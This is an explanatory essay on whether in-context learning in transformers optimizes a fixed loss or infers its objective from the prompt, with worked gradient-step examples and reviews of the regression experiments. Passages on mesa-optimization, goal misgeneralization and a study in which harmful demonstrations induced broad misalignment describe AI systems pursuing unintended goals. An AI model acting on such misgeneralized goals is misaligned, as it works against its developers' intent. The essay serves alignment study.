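# Does in-context learning infer its objective from the prompt?

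## What is in-context learning, and what could its objective be?

In-context learning is a language model's improvement on a task through material in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with French-to-English translation. Given the text "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a large language model continues with "dog". The two input-output examples, which researchers call demonstrations, are enough for the model to translate without being told to.

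Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network during in-context learning. Some think the model runs a small learning procedure while it processes the prompt. Any such procedure needs an objective, meaning a criterion by which outputs count as better or worse. Training may have fixed the objective in the weights, or the model may infer it from each prompt. Other researchers doubt that the model runs such a procedure at all.

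### Next-token prediction

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To produce longer text, a program picks one token using those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run of the model is called a forward pass.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers that repeatedly revise a vector (a list of numbers) at each token's position. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer scores how relevant that position and every earlier one are, converts the scores into proportions with the softmax function, and adds up vectors from those positions, weighted by those proportions. The network can therefore draw on the earlier word pairs when it processes the arrow after "chien".

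What each layer computes depends on the model's weights, and developers set the weights by training. They run the model on an enormous body of text and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows. The language-model loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to each actual next token:

loss = −(1/m) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here m is the number of predicted tokens. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the sum, while a probability of 0.01 would add about 4.6. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, equivalently describe the criterion as maximizing the log probability of the training text.

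A loss, in general, is a number that measures how bad some outputs are. Training lowers it by gradient steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and a gradient step moves every weight slightly the opposite way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Developers repeat this a great many times and then stop. When someone later types a prompt, the weights stay as training left them.

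Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced the term in-context learning and GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They typically gave the model 10 to 100 demonstrations before a new case, and compared the results with giving it one demonstration or only an instruction. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Brown and colleagues described in-context learning as an inner loop within the forward pass, with ordinary training as the outer loop. They deliberately took no position on whether the model learns a task from scratch in the inner loop or recognizes one from training.

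Learning from demonstrations is the best-studied form of in-context learning. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that models also improve in context from reasoning traces and from user feedback along the way.

### A loss outside the forward pass and a loss inside it

If in-context learning is an inner loop, it may have its own loss, separate from the language-model loss that developers chose for training. Training adjusts the weights to lower the language-model loss. While the model answers a prompt, nobody computes that loss against a known answer, and the weights don't change. If a forward pass lowers some loss, it must do so by adjusting temporary values in the vectors at the token positions.

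An experiment by Garg and colleagues shows the two levels. They trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million weights, on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence listed random points x, each a vector of 20 numbers, together with their values under a randomly drawn linear function f(x) = w·x, and the network had to predict the value at the next point. The outer loss was the squared error of these predictions. After training, they froze the weights and tested the network on new linear functions. With 40 demonstrations, its error fell below 0.001. Using the closest of the 32 million functions from training would have left an error of about 0.2, so the network cannot have been looking up a stored answer. Its accuracy came close to that of least squares, the textbook method that finds the w with the smallest total squared error on the demonstrations.

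The result shows that the network's answers resemble those of a method that minimizes squared error, but a network could produce such answers without lowering squared error inside its forward pass.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction in general terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimizer only if it internally searches through possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and we can't tell from its behavior alone. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching.

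Hubinger and colleagues' vocabulary has become standard. They call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. Training may sometimes produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* as the opposite of *meta*), and they call its internal criterion the mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. A system can have a behavioral objective without being an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap's behavioral objective is to behave like a bottle cap. Garg and colleagues' network matched least squares on the prompts they tried, which gives it a behavioral objective on those prompts but leaves open whether it has a mesa-objective.

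A mesa-objective is whatever internal criterion happened to do well in training, not one a programmer wrote down, and it can differ from the base objective in other settings. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, so reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. We can tell which of the two the agent pursues only by putting it in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

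### Four things a prompt might settle

The claim that a model infers its objective from the prompt has weaker and stronger versions, and the weaker ones can be true even if the stronger ones are false.

A prompt at least supplies data. Garg and colleagues' network receives different points and values in each prompt, and its predictions change with them. But the network could still be using the same criterion every time, fitting by squared error just as a spreadsheet fits a line to whatever columns a user pastes in.

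A prompt may also determine which parts of it count as inputs and which as targets. Garg and colleagues fixed this in advance by always alternating points and values in the same order. Ordinary text has no such layout, so a list of cities with their countries and populations could be read as examples of predicting the country from the city, the population from both, or the next city on the list. All three tasks could use the same error measure, but with different inputs and targets.

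That rule, the loss form, turns a prediction and a target into an error, whatever the data. Suppose a prompt lists the numbers 1, 2 and 9 and asks for the best single guess at them. The answer depends on how we measure error.

| Guess | Total squared error | Total absolute error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | **8** | 7 |
| 4 | **38** | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 41 | 11 | **4** |

Squared error penalizes large misses disproportionately, so the 9 pulls the best guess up to the mean, 4. Under absolute error the best guess is the median, 2, because raising it to 3 would bring it one closer to the 9 but one further from both the 1 and the 2. Worst-case error counts only the largest miss, which is smallest when the guess is halfway between the extremes, at 5.

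The choice of loss can even change the direction of a gradient step on the same data. With data of 1, 2 and 9 and a current guess of 3, the slope of the total squared error is 2 × (2 + 1 − 6) = −6, so a step raises the guess. The slope of the total absolute error is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, so a step lowers it.

Statisticians know this problem from forecasting. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that asking for a single-number forecast makes sense only if the forecaster is told the error measure beforehand or is asked for something specific, such as the mean or the median. In the paper's simulation of a volatile asset, one forecaster knows the process exactly and always predicts the true mean, while a pessimist predicts 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster has a much lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96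 versus 0.97).

A model cannot tell from the numbers 1, 2 and 9 alone which error a user cares about, but a prompt could indicate it, either with an instruction or with demonstrations in which the answer to each list of numbers is its median.

Finally, a prompt might determine the goal itself, meaning what the model is to achieve. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives an example with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. The task was to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 in a dialogue, after asking the user for the values of the unknowns. All ten demonstrations had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known. Two goals fit the demonstrations equally well: to ask for whatever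 is unknown, and to ask at least one question before answering. Gopher behaved as if it had the second goal. A newer model might well avoid this mistake, but the demonstrations would be ambiguous for any model, and choosing between squared and absolute error would not remove the ambiguity.

The word "objective" covers both the form of the loss and the goal. A model that takes only data from its prompt has a fixed objective. So does a model that also uses the prompt to tell inputs from targets, as long as it always measures errors by the same rule. Switching from predicting the mean to predicting the median based on the prompt is a small change of objective, and adopting a new goal is a large one.

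### Three accounts

On the fixed-objective account, in-context learning reduces an inner loss. The trained weights set the form of that loss, and the prompt supplies only the data. On the inferred-objective account, the model infers the objective from the prompt and then optimizes it. On the task-inference account, the model uses the prompt to select an input-output mapping it has already learned and applies it, without necessarily optimizing anything.

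All three accounts can explain why the model answers "dog". A model with a fixed inner loss would adjust a temporary predictor until it fitted "maison → house" and "chat → cat", then apply it to "chien". A model that infers objectives would first infer that the goal is faithful translation, then find the output that best meets that goal. Under task inference, the model only needs to recognize French-to-English translation, which was presumably common in its training text.

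The claim that a forward pass takes gradient steps rests on the fixed-objective account. The commentator nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that a hard-coded loss cannot explain in-context learning if models work out the objective from the prompt. Whether they do is unsettled, since the task-inference account also has experimental support. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about large language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) still class the mechanism as an open question. They describe an algorithmic camp, which holds that models learn during training to execute learning algorithms on their prompts, and a representation camp, which holds that demonstrations help a model retrieve what it has already stored. The inferred-objective account combines elements of both, because it has the model first recognize the objective and then optimize for it. Different accounts might also hold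 for different tasks, so that one model fits numbers by a fixed loss and translates by recognizing the task.

How well anyone can predict what a model will pursue when prompted depends on which account is right. If the inner loss is fixed, researchers could in principle identify it once, and a new prompt would change what the model fits but not what counts as a good fit. If models infer objectives, a prompt can give a model a new aim, and ambiguous demonstrations like Gopher's can give it one that nobody intended. If models only select among mappings they already have, researchers would need to study which mappings they learned in training. Anwar and colleagues stress that without understanding the mechanism, developers cannot easily foresee how a prompt will alter a model's behavior in deployment, or whether it will bypass the model's safeguards.

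A prompt with examples of bad answers in one narrow area can lead a model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful answers the same and varied only whether they were presented as demonstrations, evidence, the assistant's own earlier replies or tool output. On one Gemini model, framing them as demonstrations raised the rate of broad misalignment by 30 to 32 percentage points, but several other models showed no gap. The Gemini result fits a model that infers a goal from the framing, but it fits about as well with a model that recognizes a pattern to continue, or with a fixed inner loss that uses only material laid out as demonstrations.

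## How can a transformer take a gradient step on a fixed loss?

A transformer with frozen weights can take a gradient step only by changing the vectors at its token positions, which hold the data from the prompt. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that changing the data can affect a model's errors in the same way as changing its weights. They constructed weights that make a single attention layer take a gradient step on a squared-error loss, then showed that training can produce nearly the same weights.

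### A gradient step on two points

Suppose a prompt gives two demonstrations, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y at x = 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. The simplest linear model predicts w·x, with a single weight w. Its squared-error loss on N demonstrations is

L(w) = (1/2N) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

If w starts at 0, the model predicts 0 everywhere. Its errors are −2 and −4, and the loss is (4 + 16)/4 = 5. To get the gradient, we multiply each error by its input and average the products:

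gradient = (1/N) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ = ½ · [(−2)·1 + (−4)·2] = −5

A gradient step with step size 0.2 changes the weight by −0.2 × (−5) = 1. The weight becomes 1, the loss falls to 1.25, and the prediction at x = 3 becomes 3, which is halfway to the right answer.

The step changes the weight from w to w + Δw, so the error on each demonstration becomes (w + Δw)·xᵢ − yᵢ. This equals w·xᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ), which is the error that the old weight makes on a shifted target. In the example, we could leave the weight at 0 and lower the targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, and the errors would still be −1 and −2. A network that cannot change the weight can therefore still take the step by overwriting the targets.

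### The same step as attention

The construction uses linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax, so the layer adds to each token a sum of products of tokens. Each demonstration is one token that holds both its input and its target, here (1, 2) and (2, 4). The test token is (3, 0), with 0 in place of the unknown target.

Von Oswald and colleagues chose weights that make the relevance score of token i for token j the product of the two inputs, xᵢ·xⱼ, and make the content passed along the error w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ, where w₀ is the starting weight. The layer multiplies everything by the step size over the number of demonstrations, here 0.2/2 = 0.1. The target entry of token j therefore changes by

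(step size/N) · Σ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ·xⱼ

This expression is the gradient times the step size times xⱼ, so it equals −Δw·xⱼ, the shift in the target that we derived above. For the test token, it is 0.1 × [(−2)·1·3 + (−4)·2·3] = −3. The token becomes (3, −3), and a final step that always flips the sign gives the prediction, 3. We can also write the prediction as a weighted sum of the targets, 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3, where each weight is 0.1 times the product of the demonstration's input and the test input.

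The layer applies the same update to the demonstrations, turning them into (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer with the same weights can then take another step, which moves the prediction to 4.5, just as a second gradient step would by raising the weight to 1.5. The sums have to exclude the test token, or its own provisional answer would count as data. When the inputs are vectors, xᵢ·xⱼ becomes a dot product and everything else stays the same.

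The prompt supplies the numbers xᵢ and yᵢ, but the layer's weights make each error count in proportion to its size, which makes this the gradient of squared error. For absolute error, the layer would have to use only the sign of each error.

Kernel smoothing is a more modest description of the same arithmetic. This long-established statistical method predicts a new value by averaging known ones, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new input. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that this description fits a single layer starting from zero equally well, but argue that it is too limited for deeper networks, where each layer further corrects the targets left by the one before.

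### What training finds

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear self-attention layer on regression problems. Each prompt contained 10 demonstrations, and each input was a vector of 10 numbers between −1 and 1. A new random linear function generated the targets for each prompt, without noise. The training loss was the squared error on one test input. For comparison, they applied one gradient step to a linear model with all its weights at zero, using the step size that worked best on average over 10,000 problems.

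The trained layer reached the same loss as the gradient step. The researchers also measured how strongly each one's prediction responded to each number in the test input, which for a linear model gives its weight vector. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was close to 1, so they pointed in almost the same direction.

Different algorithms can give similar predictions, so the researchers also compared the trained layer's weights with those of the hand-built construction. Scaling some of a layer's weight matrices up and others down can leave its output unchanged, so they corrected for this before averaging the two sets of weights. The averaged layer had the same loss as both originals, whereas averaging two networks that work in different ways usually gives a higher loss.

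They then tested the layer on inputs outside its training range, where gradient descent itself goes wrong. If we double the inputs in the two-point example to 2 and 4, and the targets to 4 and 8, the same step takes the weight from 0 to 4, past the correct value of 2. On larger inputs, the trained layer's error grew in the same way as the gradient step's. I give this shared failure more weight than the shared success, because a layer that had learned exact least squares would not have overshot. When applied repeatedly at full strength, both the layer and gradient descent diverged, but with each update scaled by 0.75, both kept lowering the loss over 50 repetitions.

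The match depended on the number of different training problems. When the researchers cycled through a fixed set of 128, the layer did not align with gradient descent. With more than about 2,000, it aligned almost perfectly.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. A network that applied one layer twice beat two gradient steps, and to match it the researchers had to add a second operation, which also rewrites the inputs:

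xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ · XXᵀ · xⱼ

X is the matrix of the prompt's inputs and γ is a constant learned in training. The combined method is called GD++. It helps when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, because a step size small enough for the first direction is far too small for the second. Suppose the curvature of the loss is 10 in one direction and 1 in another. With γ = 0.05, rewriting the inputs multiplies these by (1 − 0.5)² and (1 − 0.05)², giving 2.5 and about 0.9. The ratio falls from 10 to under 3, so one step size works reasonably well for both directions.

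With GD++ the match was again almost perfect. A five-layer network also matched GD++ once the researchers tuned a separate step size and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. But averaging its weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, at least with the simple scaling correction that had worked before. So the evidence for that network is mainly about what it computes, and less about how. GD++ still minimizes squared error. The inputs in the prompt affect how fast the errors shrink in each direction, but not how the loss counts them.

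The method also works for nonlinear functions. Transformers contain small feed-forward networks that transform each token separately, and gradient descent can fit a linear model to their outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with varying amplitude and phase, giving 10 points per prompt. For comparison, they trained the feed-forward part of another network in advance, then adjusted only its last layer with one gradient step. The trained transformer closely matched this network.

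### Softmax attention and unpaired tokens

Unlike a language model, these networks use attention without a softmax, and every token they receive already combines an input with its target.

With softmax, a single attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer) could not match a gradient step. The softmax exponentiates the scores, and for a small score z the exponential is roughly 1 + z. The construction needs the product z without the constant 1. Two heads can remove the constant if one subtracts its output from the other's. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a second head greatly improved the match, and that the unwanted parts of the two heads' trained weights nearly cancelled. The layer still had trouble reaching the loss of a gradient step. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each token's vector, also weakened the match. They suspect that these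 mismatches become negligible in deep, wide transformers, but they did not test this.

To avoid needing joined tokens, the researchers trained a two-layer network on sequences that alternated inputs and targets, as text would. It took about ten times as long to train and then matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position became highly sensitive to the next token and to no other neighbor. The researchers interpret this to mean that the first layer joins each input to its target by copying, and the second takes the gradient step. They could not get this to work without softmax in the first layer, which suggests that softmax helps with copying even if it interferes with gradient descent.

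Every training prompt alternated inputs and targets in the same way, so training could build both the loss and the rule "pair each token with the next" into the weights. The first layer therefore doesn't need to infer from the prompt which tokens are inputs and which are targets.

### Which algorithm do the networks learn?

In 2022 and 2023, researchers who trained transformers on linear regression reached different conclusions about which algorithm the models used. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models' depth and architecture.

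Garg and colleagues' 12-layer network was already too accurate to be taking only one gradient step. One of the simple methods they compared it with estimates w by averaging yᵢ·xᵢ over the demonstrations. This amounts to one gradient step from zero, and it did far worse than the network. Once the prompt contained 20 demonstrations of 20-number inputs, least squares was exact and the network's error was 0.02.

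Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that transformers can implement two quite different methods. One is gradient descent. The other computes ridge regression directly, updating the solution one demonstration at a time. Ridge regression minimizes squared error plus a penalty λ on the size of the weight, and with one weight its solution is

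w = Σ xᵢ·yᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)

On the two points this is 10/(5 + λ). With λ = 0 it reduces to least squares and gives w = 2. With λ = 5 it gives w = 1, the same as the gradient step, so the two methods make the same predictions from this prompt. But on the doubled points, ridge regression gives 1.6 and the gradient step gives 4. One needs many different prompts to tell the algorithms apart.

Akyürek and colleagues made such comparisons for inputs of 8 numbers. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was still poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When the researchers added noise to the targets, a large network behaved like ridge regression with the best penalty for that amount of noise according to statistical theory. They also trained small networks, called probes, to read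 intermediate quantities from the hidden layers. The sum Σ xᵢ·yᵢ became readable at around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector at around layer 12. These results suggest that the network estimates a weight vector, but they don't show which method it uses, since both gradient descent and ridge regression would be expected to compute such quantities.

For a single linear layer, mathematicians could settle the question. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the weights with the lowest possible training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which each direction has its own step size. If the inputs are Gaussian and have variance λ in some direction, the best step size in that direction is

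1 / [(1 + 1/n)·λ + (total variance)/n]

where n is the number of demonstrations. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, every step size is the same and the method is plain gradient descent. With 10 demonstrations and inputs of 10 numbers with variance 1, it comes to about 0.48. With few demonstrations the second term makes the steps more cautious.

For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues proved only that certain critical points (weights at which the training loss has zero slope) implement several preconditioned steps. One of these points corresponds to GD++ when the inputs vary equally in all directions. In experiments with three layers, they found weights of this form with a loss close to zero, but their proof doesn't rule out weights with a lower loss.

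Even if the best weights take a gradient step, training might not reach them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that it does for a single linear layer, if the initial weights are small and have a particular balanced structure. They also worked out what the trained layer predicts:

prediction = x_test · Γ⁻¹ · (average of yᵢ·xᵢ)

The matrix Γ depends only on the length of the training prompts and on how their inputs varied, so it stays fixed after training. The layer fails on larger inputs because doubling the inputs quadruples its estimate of w, as in the two-point example, and Γ doesn't change to compensate. Training on prompts with varied input distributions did not solve this problem in a single linear layer. Larger transformers with softmax handled larger inputs better, especially after varied training, so they cannot simply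 be applying the same formula.

Zhang and colleagues also considered test prompts whose targets do not follow a linear rule, although the layer had seen only linear rules in training. If the training and test prompts are long enough, the layer's prediction approaches that of the linear function with the smallest expected squared error. The layer keeps fitting by squared error whatever the relationship between inputs and targets, as we would expect if its objective were fixed.

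*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses the same kind of initialization and shows that, as prompts get longer, training a softmax layer on linear regression comes to resemble training a linear one. In the limit of infinitely long prompts, the linear layer reaches the lowest expected error that any method could achieve. This dependence on prompt length may partly explain why softmax matched so poorly in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, which had only 10 demonstrations per prompt.

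### Faster methods and exact formulas

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the main challenge to the idea that deep transformers use gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues used the same setup as Garg and colleagues, with 12 layers and softmax, and asked how quickly the predictions improve from layer to layer. For each layer, they froze the network and retrained only the final readout to get the best predictions available at that depth. They then looked for the number of steps at which a known algorithm's errors were most similar to that layer's.

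Their preferred comparison was Newton's method in an iterative form. To solve the two-point problem exactly, we need to divide Σ xᵢ·yᵢ = 10 by Σ xᵢ² = 5. The method starts with a guess M for 1/5 and improves it using only multiplication and subtraction:

new M = 2M − 5M²

The estimated weight is then 10·M. If we start from M = 0.1, which gives the same weight as one gradient step, the two methods compare as follows.

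| Weight reached (correct value 2) | Gradient steps | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.875 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.992 | 8 | 3 |

Fu and colleagues found that each layer from about the third to the ninth made roughly as much progress as three Newton iterations. Each Newton iteration here makes as much progress as all the gradient steps up to that point combined, so gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the layers. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

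They then made the problem harder for gradient descent by letting the inputs vary 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge, while the network still matched 21 Newton iterations. The directions changed at random from prompt to prompt, so step sizes fixed in training, like those in Ahn and colleagues' single layer, could not have helped. The network must have adapted to the inputs in each prompt.

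This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in a network of this kind, but it doesn't single out Newton's method. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that accounts for the curvature of the loss, and another such method, BFGS, fitted about as well. They also cite a 2024 finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can improve as fast as Newton's method. GD++ already corrects for curvature to some extent, so the two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

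A network might also skip the iterations and compute the answer from a formula. For a line with an intercept, the least-squares prediction is

ȳ + (C/V)·(x_test − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the means of the inputs and targets, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the targets. On the two points, V is 0.25 and C is 0.5, so the slope is 2 and the prediction at x = 3 is 6. The formula requires a division, and linear attention can only multiply and add. Layer normalization can divide, however, because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its own entries.

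*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) uses this to build a two-layer network that approximates the formula. The first layer subtracts the means. The second places V and −V among entries that are otherwise tiny, so normalization divides those entries by a standard deviation dominated by V. This version, from July, needs long prompts because its averages include the test token. A November version, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026), masks the test token and no longer needs long prompts.

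There is little evidence that training finds this solution. Hagiwara trained ten such networks on prompts with 50 noisy demonstrations and checked whether normalization was dividing by V. The relevant correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two networks and ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the others. The most accurate network's output followed the least-squares formula almost exactly, with an average squared error of 0.000058. But four gradient steps with a well-chosen step size reach 0.000061, so accuracy alone cannot show which method the network uses. Hagiwara points out that two layers may be too few for that many gradient steps, and that larger networks might use gradient descent.

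The original claim still holds for a single linear layer, where later proofs support it. Deep softmax networks seem to learn a faster method, and a very small network with layer normalization may sometimes learn a formula. Which method a network learns matters less for the fixed-objective account, because gradient descent, Newton's method and the least-squares formula all minimize the same squared error, and ridge regression only adds a penalty. It matters more for whether these networks count as mesa-optimizers, as von Oswald and colleagues call theirs. A network that repeatedly improves an estimate is arguably searching for a good one, while a network that evaluates a formula is not.

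### The same loss in every experiment

All of these networks learned from regression problems with squared error as the loss. Garg and colleagues also trained separate networks on sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees, again with squared error. Hagiwara used the least-squares answers themselves as training targets.

This makes the squared error inside the networks harder to interpret. As Akyürek and colleagues explain, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by how probable the prompt makes them. If the weights of the linear function and the noise are both Gaussian, ridge regression gives exactly that average. Any network that does well in such training will therefore resemble a squared-error method, whatever it computes internally. Comparing weights in the single-layer networks provides evidence beyond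 this resemblance, but most of the evidence from deeper networks shows only the resemblance.

The training prompts also never required a different criterion, such as the median instead of the mean. A network would have gained nothing by looking in the prompt for signs of which loss to use, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether a transformer could learn to do so.

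## Why can a hard-coded loss not explain an objective inferred from the prompt?

Training built squared error into every network that von Oswald and colleagues studied. A forum post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, summarized their results. One commenter, davidad, called the results strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice, and nostalgebraist disagreed in a 2022 comment.

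### The argument

The argument starts from a distinction between two kinds of program. The first takes any function as input and returns its derivative. Software for training neural networks works this way. If a developer replaces a squared-error loss with absolute error, the software returns a different gradient. The second kind takes a number x and returns g(x), where g happens to be the derivative of some function. For example, a program that doubles its input returns 2x, which is the derivative of x², but nothing in the program refers to x², and nobody can use it to get the derivative of x³.

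According to nostalgebraist, the regression transformers are programs of the second kind, with a hard-coded function. The constructed layer computes each error w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ and multiplies it by the inputs, which gives the gradient of squared error. It never takes a loss and differentiates it. Nostalgebraist granted that someone could probably build a similar layer for absolute error, but it would have a different function hard-coded.

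Suppose that real language models infer the objective from the prompt. Then two prompts could contain the same data but call for different objectives, and the model would answer them differently. A layer with one built-in loss gives the same answer to both, so it cannot explain the difference.

The objection supposes that language models infer their objective from the prompt. Nostalgebraist did not claim that they do, and added that the results are relevant if the objective is fixed, perhaps as the language-model loss itself. The objection identifies what would count as evidence against the fixed-objective account, namely a prompt that changes the objective while the data stay the same, but it does not provide that evidence.

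Even if models infer objectives, "cannot explain" is a little too strong. A model might identify the objective in its early layers and take gradient steps on it in later ones. A layer with a hard-coded squared-error loss would then explain part of what the model does on some prompts, but not how it came to use squared error.

Nostalgebraist also objected to the word "optimizer". Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and these transformers have none. Nostalgebraist argued that the word becomes vacuous unless we require that an optimizer could adapt to a new objective, because every program maximizes some function. A program that prints "hello" maximizes the function that assigns 1 to "hello" and 0 to everything else. Nostalgebraist did think it informative to say that the transformers implement "gradient descent on squared error", as long as we treat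 that phrase as a single unit. The transformers don't contain a general gradient-descent procedure that takes squared error as its loss. One can reject this view of the word "optimizer" and still accept the argument about explanation.

### The two points under other losses

The example from the previous section shows what would have to change inside the layer. The demonstrations are x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, the starting weight is 0, and the step size is 0.2. After one step on squared error, the prediction at x = 3 is 3.

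For absolute error, only the sign of each error enters the gradient:

gradient = ½ · [(−1)·1 + (−1)·2] = −1.5

The weight rises to 0.3 and the prediction is 0.9. Worst-case error depends only on the demonstration with the largest error, which is the second one. The gradient is then (−1)·2 = −2, so the weight rises to 0.4 and the prediction is 1.2.

An attention layer could produce these predictions if each demonstration passed along the following numbers. As before, the layer weights each number by the relevance score xᵢ·xⱼ, multiplies the sum by the factor and flips the sign.

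| Loss | Passed along by (1, 2) | Passed along by (2, 4) | Factor | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −2 | −4 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Absolute error | −1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Worst-case error | 0 | −1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The relevance scores are the same in all three rows, so the layer's key and query matrices, which produce them, could stay as they are. The value matrix, which computes what each token passes along, has to change. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, it computes the error as a weighted sum of the token's entries, with constant weights. No choice of weights gives the sign of the error in general, so a step on absolute error needs an additional nonlinear operation on each token. A feed-forward network placed before the attention layer could approximate this operation. Worst-case error needs more than a per-token operation, because the network has to compare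 the errors of different tokens to find the largest.

The numbers in the prompt cannot make up for the missing operation. If we double both targets, the squared-error layer doubles its prediction from 3 to 6, but a step on absolute error still gives 0.9.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) show in *It's All Connected* how engineers can deliberately build in other losses. They describe sequence models as memories that lower an internal loss as they read, and report that almost all existing designs use either squared error or a dot-product loss. Their update for absolute error replaces each error with its sign, as in the table. The sign function jumps from −1 to 1, which can make training unstable, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. In these designs the engineer chooses the loss, as we would expect from nostalgebraist's argument.

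The three losses lead to different predictions after one step but the same final prediction. The two points lie exactly on a line, so all three losses have their minimum at w = 2, and a network that fully minimized any of them would predict 6. Von Oswald and colleagues used noiseless targets in all their experiments, so only unfinished optimization could show which loss a network was minimizing. When no line fits the data exactly, the minima differ too, just as the best single guess for 1, 2 and 9 depends on the error measure.

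### A loss constructed from the context

Von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis only partly supports the reply that the inner loss comes from the prompt. They describe gradient-based optimization of an inner loss "constructed from its in-context data". A prompt might settle the data, the roles of input and target, the loss form and the goal, but their claim covers only the data and part of the roles.

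The prompt supplies the data and determines which numbers get paired as input and target, but only through a rule in the weights that pairs each token with the next, regardless of content. The researchers suggest that in language any two tokens might form an input-target pair, even if they aren't adjacent. If a model chose its pairs by their content, the prompt would determine much more, but their experiments don't test this.

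The form of the loss stays fixed throughout. The work on squared error did not analyze logistic regression, a standard method for predicting classes rather than quantities. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) covers classification, and presents attention as a gradient step on cross-entropy, which is the negative log probability of the correct class. Cross-entropy has the same form as the language-model loss, so it is a better candidate for language than squared error. With softmax attention, the context can change the step size but not the loss.

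With class labels, it can be hard to tell which loss produced a single gradient step. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the demonstrations are x = 1 with y = 1 and x = 2 with y = −1. Starting from a weight of 0, the errors are −1 and +1, so each error equals its sign, and squared and absolute error give the same gradient, 0.5. The cross-entropy gradient for logistic regression is 0.25, but doubling the step size would produce the same update. A one-layer network that matched one of these losses on such data would therefore match all three, and we would need a second step or different targets to tell them apart.

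### How much must a prompt be able to change?

The forum post describes it as plausible that an optimizer must be retargetable, meaning that its objective can be swapped while its search procedure stays the same, but raises the question of where the cutoff lies. Suppose a circuit in a transformer could switch between gradient descent on absolute, squared and worst-case error, depending on the prompt. Would that be enough? What if no prompt could make it switch, but changing one parameter inside the network could? And how much of a circuit can we change before we have built a new one instead of retargeting the old one? The post suggests that there might be no clear cutoff.

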